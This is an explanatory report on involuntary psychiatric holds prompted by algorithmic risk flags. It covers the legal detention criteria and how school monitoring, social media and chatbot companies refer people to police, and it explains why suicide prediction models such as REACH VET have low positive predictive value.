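# Involuntary psychiatric detention prompted by algorithmic risk flags, and the physician's duty to judge independently

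## What is an involuntary psychiatric hold, and where can an algorithm enter it?

An involuntary psychiatric hold is an emergency detention for psychiatric evaluation, usually lasting hours or days. Police officers or clinicians detain a person without consent, usually before any court has heard the case, because they believe that a mental disorder has made the person dangerous or unable to meet basic needs. Commitment, the longer form of involuntary hospital care, requires further medical certification and, in many places, approval from a court or tribunal.

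Holds have usually begun with a worried person, such as a parent, neighbor or doctor, but software can now raise the first concern too. Programs scan medical records, school accounts and chatbot conversations and produce flags, which are alerts that a named person may be at risk of harming themselves or others. Some flags reach the police, and some of the people flagged then end up in a hospital against their will, where a physician has to decide whether they should stay. How much a flag can influence that decision depends partly on where in the process it arrives.

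### From first concern to release or commitment

Every US state and many other countries have a procedure of this kind. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) traces Pennsylvania's procedure step by step in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh.

A relative or neighbor who sees or hears something alarming calls a public hotline and describes it to a government delegate. The delegate decides whether the account is serious enough to bring the person in for evaluation, and approves 84% of calls. The delegate can refuse if the caller did not personally witness the behavior or hear the words, so someone who calls only to pass on a software alert might be turned down. Police officers and physicians can bypass the delegate and certify a case themselves. Friends and family made 48.8% of the referrals that Emanuel and colleagues studied, police officers 22.5% and medical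 professionals 17.5%.

Police then take the person to an emergency department. A physician, who need not be a psychiatrist, talks with the person, observes their behavior and talks with whoever made the referral. If the physician thinks the person poses a danger now because of mental illness, the hospital may keep the person for up to five days on that judgment alone. For a longer stay, the inpatient doctors must petition a court, which can add 20 days at first and 90 or 180 days later.

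Florida's statute is unusually explicit about how a hold must end. The Florida Senate's *394.463 Involuntary examination* (2025) requires the facility to do one of four things: release the person (back to police custody if they face criminal charges), release them for voluntary outpatient treatment, ask them to consent to voluntary admission, or petition a court for involuntary services. *Florida* (May 2026), a summary of the law by the Treatment Advocacy Center, an American advocacy group, lists the same four outcomes.

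A mistaken hold can do more harm than the loss of a few days. In Allegheny County, chance largely decides which physician evaluates a person, and some physicians hospitalize more readily than others. Emanuel and colleagues used this variation to estimate the effects of hospitalization on people whom some physicians would hospitalize and others would send home. In the three months after evaluation, hospitalization raised the probability of death by suicide or overdose by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%, and the probability of a violent crime charge by 2.6 points, from a base of 3.3%. Lost earnings and disrupted housing may be part of the reason. These results are preliminary, come from one county, and do not apply to people whom every physician would hospitalize. But physicians may well disagree about someone who arrives mainly because of an ambiguous alert.

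### The detention criteria and the two powers behind them

The legal conditions for a hold, called the detention criteria, usually combine a mental disorder with danger to self, danger to others or an inability to meet basic needs. California calls this inability grave disability, and its legislature recently widened the definition. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 416 (Krell)* (2025), the older definition covered people whose mental disorder left them unable to provide for their own food, clothing and shelter. The new one adds personal safety and necessary medical care, and it also covers severe substance use disorders. Counties could delay the change until January 1, 2026. The danger criteria did not change, and the dangerous behavior must still result from a mental health disorder, according to San Diego County's *Welfare and Institutions Code § 5150 Training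 and Operations Manual* (2026). *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) describes such changes as part of a national move toward wider commitment powers.

The criteria are based on two state powers. Danger to others falls under the police power, which allows a state to confine people to protect the community. Inability to meet basic needs falls under *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), which allows a state to care for people who cannot care for themselves. Danger to self also falls mostly under *parens patriae*, because the person confined is the person at risk.

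The US Supreme Court set an outer limit on both powers in *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975). Kenneth Donaldson spent almost 15 years in a Florida state hospital after his father, who thought his son had delusions, started commitment proceedings. The trial evidence showed that Donaldson had never been a danger to others, and nothing suggested that he was suicidal. He had supported himself for about 14 years before his commitment. A halfway house offered to take him in, and an old college friend offered four times, but the hospital's superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused every offer. The Court held unanimously that a state cannot confine, "without more", a nondangerous person who can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. A diagnosis alone therefore cannot justify indefinite custody, and even a confinement that began lawfully must end once its basis no longer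 exists.

The Court did not decide whether a state may confine a harmless person for treatment, and it sent the question of O'Connor's personal liability for damages back to the lower court. In a footnote, it read "dangerous to himself" broadly enough to include a person who is not suicidal but is helpless to avoid the ordinary hazards of freedom, which is close to the idea of grave disability.

Four years later, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court decided how certain the state must be before it commits someone. Frank Addington's mother had asked for his indefinite commitment after he was arrested for threatening her. He conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was dangerous. The Court required an intermediate standard of proof, usually called clear and convincing evidence. It considered the usual civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence (roughly, more likely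 than not), too low because a person wrongly committed loses far more than the state does when it wrongly lets someone go. It did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because psychiatric diagnosis seldom permits that much certainty. The Court also worried that a jury might commit someone over "a few isolated instances of unusual conduct". That worry applies at least as well to software that has seen a handful of messages.

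Both cases concerned long confinement. The legal threshold for starting a hold is much lower. California requires "probable cause", Florida requires "reason to believe", and England and Wales require that a person "appears" to a constable to have a mental disorder and to need immediate care or control. An algorithmic flag usually arrives at this early stage, when the threshold is lowest and no judge is involved.

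### California, Florida, and England and Wales

California's main rules for involuntary holds are in *Welfare and Institutions Code Section 5150* (2025), and Florida's are in section 394.463, part of the Baker Act. In England and Wales, section 136 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* gives the police a brief emergency power, and section 2 allows a longer admission for assessment.

| | California, section 5150 | Florida, Baker Act | England and Wales, section 136 | England and Wales, section 2 |
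|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Police; senior or attending staff of a facility the county has designated; designated crisis team members and other professionals | Police; a court; physicians, psychologists and other listed professionals who have examined the person in the past 48 hours | Police, but not in a private home | An approved mental health professional or, rarely, the nearest relative, on two doctors' recommendations |
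| Maximum length | 72 hours from first detention | 72 hours from arrival at the facility, with some extension over weekends and holidays | 24 hours, usually from arrival at a place of safety; up to 12 more in some cases | 28 days from admission |
| Who must examine | The professional in charge of the facility, or a designee, before admission | A physician, a clinical psychologist, or a psychiatric nurse working under a protocol with a psychiatrist | A doctor examines; an approved mental health professional interviews | Two doctors, one of them approved as a mental health specialist |

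*Welfare and Institutions Code section 5151*, reproduced by Public.Law, requires California's examiner to see the person face to face, either in the room or over live video. In England, the extra 12 hours under section 136 are for people whom staff cannot assess in time for clinical reasons, according to the Lancashire and South Cumbria NHS Foundation Trust, a public health provider. An English admission under section 2 normally needs the agreement of two doctors and an approved mental health professional, a specially authorized practitioner who is often a social worker (Mental Health Law Online, *Section 2*).

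A facility in California can hold someone for weeks before a judge reviews the case. After the first 72 hours, it may certify the person for 14 more days, and then for another 30 if the person remains gravely disabled. According to the Senate committee's analysis, none of these stages requires a judge unless the person files a habeas corpus petition challenging the detention in court. The person does have a lesser check, the right to a review hearing within four days of the start of the 14-day hold, according to Disability Rights California, a legal advocacy organization. Only a conservatorship, under which someone else takes charge of a gravely disabled person's care for up to a year at a time, requires the county to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

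Many people in crisis arrive at hospitals where nobody has the authority to place a 5150 hold, so the staff must wait for an outsider who does. The California Department of Health Care Services' *Assembly Bill 416* describes an October 2025 law that requires counties to treat emergency physicians as eligible for that authority, though each county still decides which individuals receive it.

The law in England and Wales is also changing. The Mental Health Act 2025 will amend the 1983 Act, but the parts in force since February 18, 2026 do not change sections 2 or 136, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no timetable for the rest. As of August 2026, *Section 136 of the Mental Health Act* (2026), a guide from the English charity Rethink Mental Illness, also says that more changes are to come. One will stop the police from using cells as places of safety, though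 the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) warns that full implementation may take ten years.

### How many people

The best available estimate for the United States is a rough one of about 1.2 million holds a year. No federal data set appears to count them. Lee and Cohen (2020), in *Incidences of Involuntary Psychiatric Detentions in 25 U.S. States*, searched state health and court websites and found 591,402 emergency detentions in 24 states in 2014, or 357 per 100,000 people. Those states held about half the country's population. If the same rate applied to the whole country today, the total would be about 1.2 million, the number Emanuel and colleagues give.

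Lee and Cohen call these "involuntary hospitalizations", which is a little misleading because they counted emergency detentions, some of which end with the person going home. They also counted events rather than people, so someone police brought in twice appears twice. In Florida, the number of distinct people was about 78% of the number of detentions. Other errors make the count too low. Colorado's figures, for instance, had left out hospitals without a state designation, and 75 of these reported 18,701 holds in eight months of 2018 once the state required them to report. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* calls the national figure a likely underestimate.

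State rates ranged from 29 per 100,000 in Connecticut to 966 in Florida. A 33-fold difference in how likely people are to be in crisis is implausible, so law, local practice and record keeping must explain much of the gap. More recent evidence suggests that commitments are rising. *Involuntary Inpatient Civil Commitment*, by Karakus and colleagues, covers 32 states and the District of Columbia from 2010 to 2022. Rates rose significantly in nine of the states and in the District, and fell significantly in none. The average increase was 3.78 commitments per 100,000 people each year, according to Psychiatric News (2025). None of these counts shows how many cases began with software.

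### Where flags come from

Some flags come from models that health systems run on medical records. Such a model uses information such as diagnoses, prescriptions and earlier emergency visits to calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely an outcome such as a suicide attempt is. Patients who score above a chosen cut-off get a flag, which normally goes to a clinician who can read the chart and call the patient with questions.

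School monitoring software looks for language about suicide or violence in what students write and search for on school accounts. An employee of the software company or the school may check an alert before anyone else is told, which is called human review. The people who then have to act are mostly counselors and administrators, who may call a parent or the police. They may know the student well, but few can make a diagnosis.

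Social media and chatbot companies similarly scan posts and conversations, but their reviewers have never met the user and may have only an account name and a rough location. If a reviewer judges the danger urgent, the company's main option outside its own product is to contact emergency services, which may send officers to see whether the person is safe, known as a welfare check.

These origins matter because a person's history alone may not meet the detention criteria, and a model that runs on medical records relies largely on that history. In California, an officer or clinician may consider psychiatric history but cannot hold someone on history alone, as Disability Rights California's *Involuntary Treatment Holds* explains. Florida's danger criterion requires evidence from "recent behavior". A student's message from last night can count as recent behavior if the student really wrote it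 and meant it, but it is hard to describe a high score derived from five years of prescriptions that way.

### A reason to look and a reason to detain

Someone can treat an algorithmic risk flag as a prompt to check on a person or as a reason to detain them. In California, the written application for a 5150 hold must state how the person's condition came to the attention of whoever is detaining them and, separately, that there is probable cause to believe the person meets the criteria. A flag fits naturally in the first statement. For the second, San Mateo County Health tells its staff to write down observable behaviors.

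Suppose a chatbot company reports a user's message about suicide, and an officer visits her. If she is holding a bottle of pills and says she means to take them, the officer has a reason to detain her that doesn't depend on the alert. If she is calm, explains that she was writing a story and shows the officer the draft, the alert has served its purpose by prompting the visit. An officer who takes her to the hospital anyway, because the company rated the message high-risk, is relying on the software's rating instead of direct observation.

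The flag may then reappear at the hospital. Florida requires the officer's report to go into the patient's clinical record, and the examining clinician must consider what "knowledgeable individuals" say about the patient's condition and behavior. Clinicians call this collateral information, and it is often valuable. But if the report mostly repeats the alert, a clinician who reads both may mistake them for independent sources that agree.

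## How does a flag bring police to someone's door?

After software raises a flag, at least one person usually reads it and decides whether to tell the police. Flags from medical records normally go to a clinician, so the routes to police mostly begin at schools, social media companies and chatbot companies. Only the school route has a published count of flags that ended in involuntary holds.

### School monitoring

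Thousands of US school districts use monitoring software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, according to the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). The software scans what students write on school accounts and devices, including chats they think are private. A reviewer at the company or in the district may check an alert before it goes to school officials. The police can receive it at the same time as the officials.

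School officials can find out more about an alert than anyone else on this route, because they can talk to the student, call the parents and ask the friends who were in the chat what happened. An officer who gets the alert directly starts with the words on the screen. Students also use these accounts at home, so the officer may go to the family's house. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Lurye that the software has "routinized law enforcement access and presence in students' lives".

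State law can leave a school no choice about whether to call the police. Since 2023, Tennessee has required that any threat of mass violence against a school be reported to police immediately. That August, a 13-year-old girl at a Tennessee middle school was chatting with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and kept her parents from speaking to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

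Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the product, which is meant to catch early warning signs before they become a police matter. He wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". But if the reporting law covered her message, the officials had little discretion to do that.

The process can take minutes. A West Palm Beach arts school was trying out Lightspeed Alert when two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. According to a classmate who heard the story from the teacher, the software had already detected it, and someone took the students away about five minutes later. If that timing is right, nobody had time to do much more than read the alert.

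#### Polk County, Florida

The clearest link between flags and psychiatric holds comes from Polk County, Florida, whose school district has more than 100,000 students. Officers told the school board at public meetings that the district's safety program had received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations under the Baker Act, or about one for every seven alerts.

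That ratio could mislead, because the safety program may have received only some of the software's alerts. Gaggle sent about 120 alerts a month to the much smaller district of Lawrence, Kansas, while the Polk total works out to about ten a month. Someone in Polk had probably already screened out the trivial ones, although different software settings could also explain the gap. If someone did screen them, the share of all alerts that ended in a hold was well below one in seven.

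The figures also do not show how many of the students the examining clinician judged to meet the detention criteria, or how many went home the same day. Nor do they show how many of the students a parent or counselor was already worried about, or whether some students appear more than once. Without those facts, nobody can say whether Gaggle found 72 children in danger or sent many of them to a hospital unnecessarily. The district did not comment to Lurye.

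#### Lawrence, Kansas

Lawrence has better records of the earlier steps. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms over homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Members of a photography class had to go to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their photos. The software had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, but the students cleared themselves with copies kept elsewhere. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

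Lawrence officials also say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That claim deserves some weight, since a few real emergencies could justify a lot of wasted reviewing. But it is the district's own count, and it does not show how many of those students would have come to someone's attention without the software. It is hard to know how often flags are right more generally, because the companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates. The Lawrence figures mainly show how much the route to the police depends on the school's own check. If every alert had gone straight to an officer, hundreds of police contacts would have begun with something harmless.

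### Facebook's emergency calls

Facebook built an early large-scale system through which a private company could alert the police. From 2017 it used pattern-recognition software to find posts that suggested suicidal intent. The company could then prompt the user's friends to get in touch, and in urgent cases an employee could call emergency services.

The employee who alerts the police may be on a different continent from the user. In November 2018, a 21-year-old man in the Indian state of Maharashtra posted a suicide note, and an employee in Texas reportedly told the police. Mumbai officers then went to his home. *Digitising Involuntary Psychiatric Intervention and Other Coercive Measures* recounts the case and notes that Indian law gives those officers the power to start involuntary psychiatric care. It is unclear whether they used that power.

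Facebook reported in 2018 that it had prompted more than 1,000 "wellness checks" by first responders. That count of dispatches does not show how many of the people were in danger, or how many the police took to a hospital. Facebook also left unclear whether it gave responders the user's location and what it did with the information afterwards. Its parent company, Meta, has continued to search for suicidal posts automatically, but the public evidence about its emergency calls has hardly grown since then.

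A police visit carries risks even when it is meant to help. Writing about Facebook's checks, the ethicists Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen cited figures showing that US police killed 1,362 people with mental health problems between 2015 and August 2020, 23% of all police killings in that period. These figures cover every kind of police encounter, so they don't measure the danger of a welfare check, but they are a reason to weigh the risk of sending officers.

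Social media companies also report threats against other people. A Florida lawyer told Lurye about a teenage client who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours.

### OpenAI's process

In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, outlines how it decides whether to call the police. The first three rows of this table follow that outline, and the last draws on cases that reporters have since described.

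| Stage | Who handles the flag | What they know | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and other automated tools | What users write and how they behave on the service | Whether to flag a conversation or an account |
| Human review | Trained reviewers | The flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time | Whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate |
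| Investigation | Staff using structured criteria to assess overall risk, with mental health and behavioral experts for difficult cases | The same material with added context | Whether to notify the police |
| Police response | Often the FBI first, then local officers | The user's identity and messages, sometimes without ChatGPT's replies | Whether to visit, investigate, arrest or start a hold |

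In this outline, the police are the first to speak to the user. The reviewers may have read months of conversation, possibly more than the user's family has heard, but they cannot observe the user's manner or ask what a sentence meant. OpenAI does not list the criteria it uses to assess risk. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral to the police. A user may not learn of the referral until officers arrive.

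Reviewers may also be short of time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Delay is a particular problem for a hold, which depends on the person's current condition. Someone who wrote in despair on Monday may be calm, or much worse, by the time an officer arrives on Friday.

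In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that it might report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for users' privacy. The 2026 outline still provides for police referrals only when others are at risk. ChatGPT gives suicidal users the details of crisis services, encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. OpenAI may also notify the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. Adults can now name a trusted contact, although Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature*, reports that the feature is hard to find.

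So if OpenAI follows its published policy, it should not alert the police about an adult's message that concerns suicide alone, even though danger to self is one of the usual grounds for a hold. A threat to kill someone else and then oneself could still lead to a police report, because it puts another person at risk.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's threshold for calling the police is lower now than it was in mid-2025. The threshold came to public attention through a case that began in June 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been discussing gun violence. A human reviewer considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old former pupil, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

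O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence later that month. At the time of the ban, the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". It had since made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could identify a risk of imminent violence even if the user never discussed a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

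The looser criteria apparently came between the ban and the shooting, since O'Leary dated the work on them to "several months ago". The letter mentions no re-examination of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rule. After the shooting, the company promised direct contacts with Canadian police, periodic reviews of the thresholds in its detection software and better detection of banned users who return. It made the last promise because its systems had missed a second account belonging to the attacker, which OpenAI found after the attacker's name became public.

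British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it could have prevented the shooting, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026). Whether a company has a duty to report is a separate legal question. Nobody can know what a referral would have changed. Officers would have received alarming conversations about eight months before the attack, and OpenAI saw no imminent plan in them. The officers would then have had to decide whether the person met the conditions for an arrest or a hold.

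A lower threshold will flag more people like this attacker, along with more people who would never have hurt anyone. The tips will also be vaguer. When a tip includes a target, a means and a time, an officer can check whether the named person is safe, whether there is a gun in the house and whether the date has passed. Without those details, the officer has less to rely on besides the company's opinion.

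### Referrals in 2026

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. The company said these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no figures for earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which figures the reports will contain.

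The authorities can also approach the company first, with an emergency request for a user's data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 such requests in the first half of 2026. The figures for the two kinds of contact cover different periods, but OpenAI now seems to contact the police on its own initiative far more often than governments send it emergency requests.

Reporters have traced one of OpenAI's referrals from start to finish. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a breakup. Over two months, his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and described a plan to shoot her and then himself. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI. The FBI passed the record to the Palm Beach County sheriff's office about six days before his arrest, according to 爱范儿's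 *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Palm Beach Post's reporting. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), another Chinese article, which draws on USA Today, adds that the record contained only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

The flag prompted the police to check that the woman was safe. She had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her, which gave the police evidence that did not depend on OpenAI's judgment. Detectives compared the screenshots with the chats, decided that the threat was credible and arrested him on May 29. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a Korean news report. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation.

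In a more contested case from Brazil, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because a sentence that looks like a plan may have been an answer to a question or part of a story the chatbot was helping to write. A doctor who received the same one-sided record as collateral information would have the same difficulty interpreting it.

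### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, appears to follow a similar sequence, but it has published less about its threshold. On September 26, 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software looks for key phrases and threatening content, and a human review team passed her messages to law enforcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies then detained her at home without incident.

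She said later that she uses AI like a "diary". By September 30 she faced a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats. As TechSpot notes, that law applies only to messages sent in a way that lets another person view them, so her case may test whether the law covers a chat with software.

In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counted two Anthropic referrals within six weeks and found no published threshold for either. One concerned a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. In *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, Downing (2026) says at least three such conversations have reached police since August, though some may have come from other companies.

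*Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), published by the San Francisco Focal, a little-known local outlet, gives a higher figure of at least nine police reports during 2026 about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices. Five involved threats made in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave the police identifying information about the users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Any employer might report threats against its staff, so these cases differ from screening the public for danger. Still, if the account is right, police cannot assume that a company believes every threat it reports. An officer would want to know about those doubts before deciding how to approach the house.

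Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police if it believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". "Any person" seems to include the user, so the policy appears to permit reporting a user's suicide risk to the police. OpenAI has said it does not make such reports. The Anthropic referrals that reporters have described all concern threats to other people.

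### Which routes end in a hospital

School flags have led to documented psychiatric holds in Polk County. Facebook's flags are documented as leading to police visits. *Digitising Involuntary Psychiatric Intervention and Other Coercive Measures* adds that suicide alerts appear to have triggered police powers of psychiatric detention in some cases, but it doesn't give a number. The chatbot referrals that reporters have followed ended in arrest or criminal custody, and no news report appears to describe one that ended in a psychiatric hold.

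Such holds may have happened without anyone reporting them. Journalists can learn of an arrest from charges and court dates, but hospital records are confidential. OpenAI has not disclosed the outcomes of the 200 or more referrals it made in a single quarter, and some of the people referred may well have gone to a hospital instead of a jail. When officers visit someone who has threatened others and also seems mentally ill, they may have grounds for either an arrest or a hold.

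## How often is a flag right about the person it names?

Most people whom software flags for suicide risk do not attempt suicide or die by it in the period the prediction covers. The share who do depends partly on the software, but more on how common the outcome is among the people it scans.

The best evidence comes from models that run on medical records, because researchers can look up which patients later attempted suicide or died. The school counts from Polk County and Lawrence do not show which students later came to harm.

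### The arithmetic of a rare outcome

An officer or doctor who receives a flag needs to know the software's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. This value depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. The base rate is how common the outcome is in the whole group.

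Suppose software scans a million people, of whom 1,000 (0.1%) will have the outcome. With a sensitivity of 50%, it flags 500 of those 1,000. With a specificity of 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,000, or 49,950 people. Of the 50,450 flags in total, 500 are right, or about 1%.

Now suppose the base rate is 5%. The software flags 25,000 of the 50,000 people who will have the outcome and 47,500 of the 950,000 who won't. A flag is now right about 34% of the time, although the software hasn't changed.

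The likelihood ratio makes this calculation quicker. It is the sensitivity divided by the share of unaffected people who are flagged, which here is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999, so the outcome is about ten times as likely after a flag, but only about 1% of flags are right.

### What two large reviews found

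The models that researchers have tested perform much like the one in this example. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, sensitivity was about 45%, so more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had scored below the cut-off. Specificity was 93% to 95%. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide, 17% for self-harm that needed hospital treatment, and 9% for either. The models did no better than the older questionnaires and checklists that many clinical guidelines advise against using.

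Those percentages apply to groups with fairly high base rates, such as psychiatric patients. Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 would perform over one year in other groups.

| Group and outcome | Base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
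| Self-harm in the general population | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 65.6% |

Software that scans students or chatbot users covers a population closer to the general public than to recently discharged patients. The one-year window also makes the models look more accurate than they would be for a hold, which concerns the next few days. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. A likelihood ratio of 20, better than the pooled models achieved, would give a positive predictive value of 58% for the year and 30% for the four weeks.

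Some published figures look far better because of how researchers chose their samples. A case-control study compares people who had the outcome with people who did not, often in roughly equal numbers. Edgcomb and colleagues did this with 600 American children in emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves, and their model had a positive predictive value of 90%. Su and colleagues studied 8,366 young emergency patients, 0.7% of whom had the outcome, and their model had a positive predictive value of 5%. Edgcomb's model was somewhat better, but at a base rate of 0.7% its flags would have been right only about 7% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how common the outcome was in the test to interpret a claim that a model is "90% accurate".

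Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive treatment. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) is more favorable and calls blanket criticism of such models "not evidence-based". It reviews 167 models and 29 external validations (tests on patients other than those used to build the model). Its main measure is the C index, the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. The median in external validations was 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, which is similar to the scores of models that doctors use for heart disease.

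Both review teams had a low opinion of the research as a whole. Spittal's team judged only three of its 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that researchers had externally validated just 14 of the 167 models, and they rated every study that built a model as being at high risk of bias. Their favorable verdict applies to five models that ranked new patients well and gave reasonably accurate probabilities.

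But a model can do both of those things and still produce mostly false alarms. If it gives a thousand people a 1% risk and ten of them have the outcome, its probabilities are accurate, but flags on all thousand would be wrong for 990 of them. One of the five models, which Simon and colleagues built to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, also appears in Spittal's review. It has a sensitivity of 48%, a specificity of 96% and a positive predictive value of 0.3%. Another, OxMIS, estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with severe mental illness. In one external validation, it gave only 1.3% of patients a risk above 5%, and it tended to overestimate the risk at that level.

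The reviews therefore disagree more about how to use the numbers than about the numbers themselves. A good risk ranking can help a clinic that has 20 appointments for 200 patients. But a doctor deciding whether to detain the patient at the top of the list needs to know how likely harm is, and even with the best models that probability is usually a few percent or less.

### REACH VET

The largest test of such a model in everyday care is REACH VET, a program the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs in its national health system for veterans. Since 2017 it has scored every patient's suicide risk monthly and flagged the top 0.1%. It has flagged more than 130,000 veterans, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

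Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018 and checked patients' outcomes over the 30 days after each. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients, and 3.4 of those flagged died by suicide. The positive predictive value was 0.054%, or about one death per 1,850 flagged patients. About 98% of the patients who died by suicide had not been flagged. When the researchers counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, the positive predictive value rose to 5.2%, but the flag still missed 85.5% of cases.

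These results partly reflect the program's design. About 180 VA patients die by suicide each month, so even a perfect model that flagged 6,300 people could be right about only 2.8% of them. The model did find people at unusual risk, since flagged patients died by suicide at 19 times the rate of the others. The program was already running in 2018 and might have prevented some deaths that would have counted as correct predictions, but Harris's team thinks this effect was minimal.

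That judgment relies on *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), which covered 173,313 people. The study compared flagged patients with patients just below the cut-off, before and after the flag, and then made the same comparison for the years before the program began. This helps separate the program's effect from the improvement that many people show after a crisis anyway. The program was associated with a 5% lower probability of a documented suicide attempt, and with fewer emergency visits and psychiatric admissions. It had no detectable effect on suicide deaths.

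Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and again found no effect on deaths. But they estimated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicide risk, and they had 266,246 observations, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The VA has since updated the model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide* reports that the new version, REACH VET 2.0, uses 650 predictors and data on more than seven million veterans, and that it finds more cases and concentrates risk better than its predecessor. But as long as the program flags about 6,300 people a month, no model can raise its positive predictive value for suicide within 30 days much above 3%.

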